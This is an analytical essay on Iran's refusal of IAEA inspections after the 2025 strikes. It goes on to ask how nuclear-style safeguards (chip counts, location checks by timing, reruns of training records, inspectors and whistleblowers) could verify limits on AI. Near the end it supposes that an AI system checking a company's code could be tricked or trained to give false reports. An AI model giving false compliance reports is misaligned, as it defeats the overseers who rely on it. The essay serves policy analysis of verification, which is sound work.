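On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The original complaint dated from before the war. On 12 June 2025 the board had found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The council imposed sanctions after the 2006 referral, but Russia and China voted against this one and can veto any council action (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran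 to UN Security Council*, 2026). The old UN sanctions had also returned in 2025, so the council had less left to threaten Iran with.

### What a refusal proves

The International Atomic Energy Agency says it can't conclude that there has been no diversion, but this doesn't mean that Iran has diverted anything. The uranium may be under rubble, or Iran may have moved it, either to protect it from bombing or to make a weapon. The agency can't tell from Vienna which of these happened.

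A refusal to admit inspectors is still evidence, but its strength depends on how many innocent governments would also refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a government has diverted its uranium, and that a guilty government would always refuse. If one innocent government in ten would refuse, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to 71%. If the government has just been bombed, perhaps eight innocent ones in ten would refuse, and a refusal raises the chance only to 24%. The bombing of Iran therefore makes its refusal harder to interpret. It may also have raised the initial chance of guilt by giving Iran a better reason to want a bomb.

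Iran argues that the attackers caused the problem. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the board that Iran would "not accept being bombed on the one hand" while having to give details of sites and materials on the other, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. He complained that the agency's member states had condemned Israel's raid on Iraq in 1981 but not these much larger attacks. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that a deputy foreign minister told Iranian television the inspections were probably meant to show how well American weapons had worked.

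Iran also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, saying the money might tempt inspectors to spy. It has promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allow, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that no technical obstacle prevents inspections and that Iran is "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, says that a country may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He has offered to bring inspectors back gradually. He says that the Cairo agreement dealt with Iran's worries about safety and contamination, but that Iran then changed its condition and asked for a wider political deal first.

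Grossi has the better legal case, since Iran is still a member of the NPT, but the reply doesn't address Iran's fear of another attack. An inspector's report identifying which tunnel holds the uranium would help an attacker, and both rounds of strikes followed critical IAEA findings. This timing doesn't show that inspections caused the strikes. Israel would probably have worried about uranium enriched to 60% whoever had reported it, and keeping inspectors out gives the attackers another reason to assume the worst.

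The bombing of Iran may have weakened other governments' incentive to admit inspectors. Iran had inspectors in its enrichment plants almost every day, while North Korea expelled its inspectors and has not been bombed. A promise not to attack declared sites might restore some of that incentive. India and Pakistan made one in 1988, and every January they exchange lists of the nuclear sites it covers. Trump has instead kept threatening new strikes. On 29 November 2026, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Mohammad Eslami, said that inspectors could not return until the IAEA condemned the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*.

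Even if inspectors returned, they couldn't rely on their old records of the uranium, because bombs may have burst some containers. If they recovered 90% of the uranium enriched to 60%, the missing 44 kilograms would be enough for one bomb, and they might never learn whether that uranium was in the rubble.

### Checking limits on AI

Proposals for a treaty on AI borrow heavily from nuclear safeguards, starting with declarations and inspections. How much already exists varies a good deal:

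| Proposal | Closest nuclear method | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Counting fuel rods | Serial numbers, sales records, some checks at customers' sites | A reliable count for any large country |
| Inspecting data centres | Routine inspections | Satellite pictures of large sites, visits to check exports | A tested way to see what the chips are doing without exposing secrets |
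| Reporting from the chip | Seals and cameras | Chips that can prove their identity, software that checks location | Protection against a government that can take the chip apart |
| Monitoring research | Interviews, reading scientific papers | The same tools, used for other purposes | Any working system for AI research |

Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because they come in whole units and inspectors can count them without measurement error. But inspectors need a correct total to compare their count with, and establishing one took a lot of work in South Africa even though the government cooperated. China's total is very uncertain because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in. Smugglers can also swap labels, so inspectors would have to test the hardware as well as read its serial number. If they found a shortfall like Megaspeed's, they would need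 other evidence to learn where the missing chips went.

Inspectors would have little trouble finding the largest data centres, which use as much power as a city. Small ones would be harder to find, because eight H100s draw only about ten kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car uses. Computation also leaves no residue that inspectors could swab for, so they would have to rely on records to learn what a chip had computed.

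The chip could supply some of those records. A trusted computer can check the chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a computer in Singapore within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy. The test also fails if someone has copied the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, and researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys from hardware that was supposed to protect them.

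Other proposals would have the chip record what it computes. A developer would save copies of a model during training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training to check that each saved copy leads to the next. If 5% of the record were false, rerunning 60 stretches would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch. Reruns can differ slightly from the original results, so inspectors would have to allow a margin of error, as they do when accounting for plutonium, and a developer might be able to hide cheating within that margin. Researchers have tried parts of this method on small models, but no two rival governments have used it. It also covers only declared chips, a limit similar to that of nuclear safeguards in Iraq before 1991.

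Limits on chips would leave people free to find better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore lists 28 possible ways for governments to check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research, though Scher says some are not ready for use. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty.

Much of this research is hard to detect because it needs so little equipment. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would need more chips to be sure its ideas worked at scale, and that would make it easier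 to find.

People may be easier to watch than small clusters. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter for the most advanced AI. He suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and paying whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does with 10 to 30% of the fines it collects. Chang Hsien-yi's flight from Taiwan is a good precedent for this method and shows its value. Scher also proposes interviews, search warrants from an international judge and full-time inspectors inside AI companies, like those the United States has kept at its nuclear power stations since 1978. His model for short-notice searches, the Chemical Weapons Convention, is less encouraging. Members can demand a search anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

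Another of his ideas is to have an AI system read a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. This would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. But each side would have to trust that the company had given the system all its code, and that nobody had tricked the system or trained it to give false reports.

Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on advanced AI to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law, though he calls the figure speculative. His estimate also assumes that people do the work. If AI systems take over most of it, inspectors could monitor them more closely than they could ethically monitor people, but a secret project could easily add researchers by copying its AI systems.
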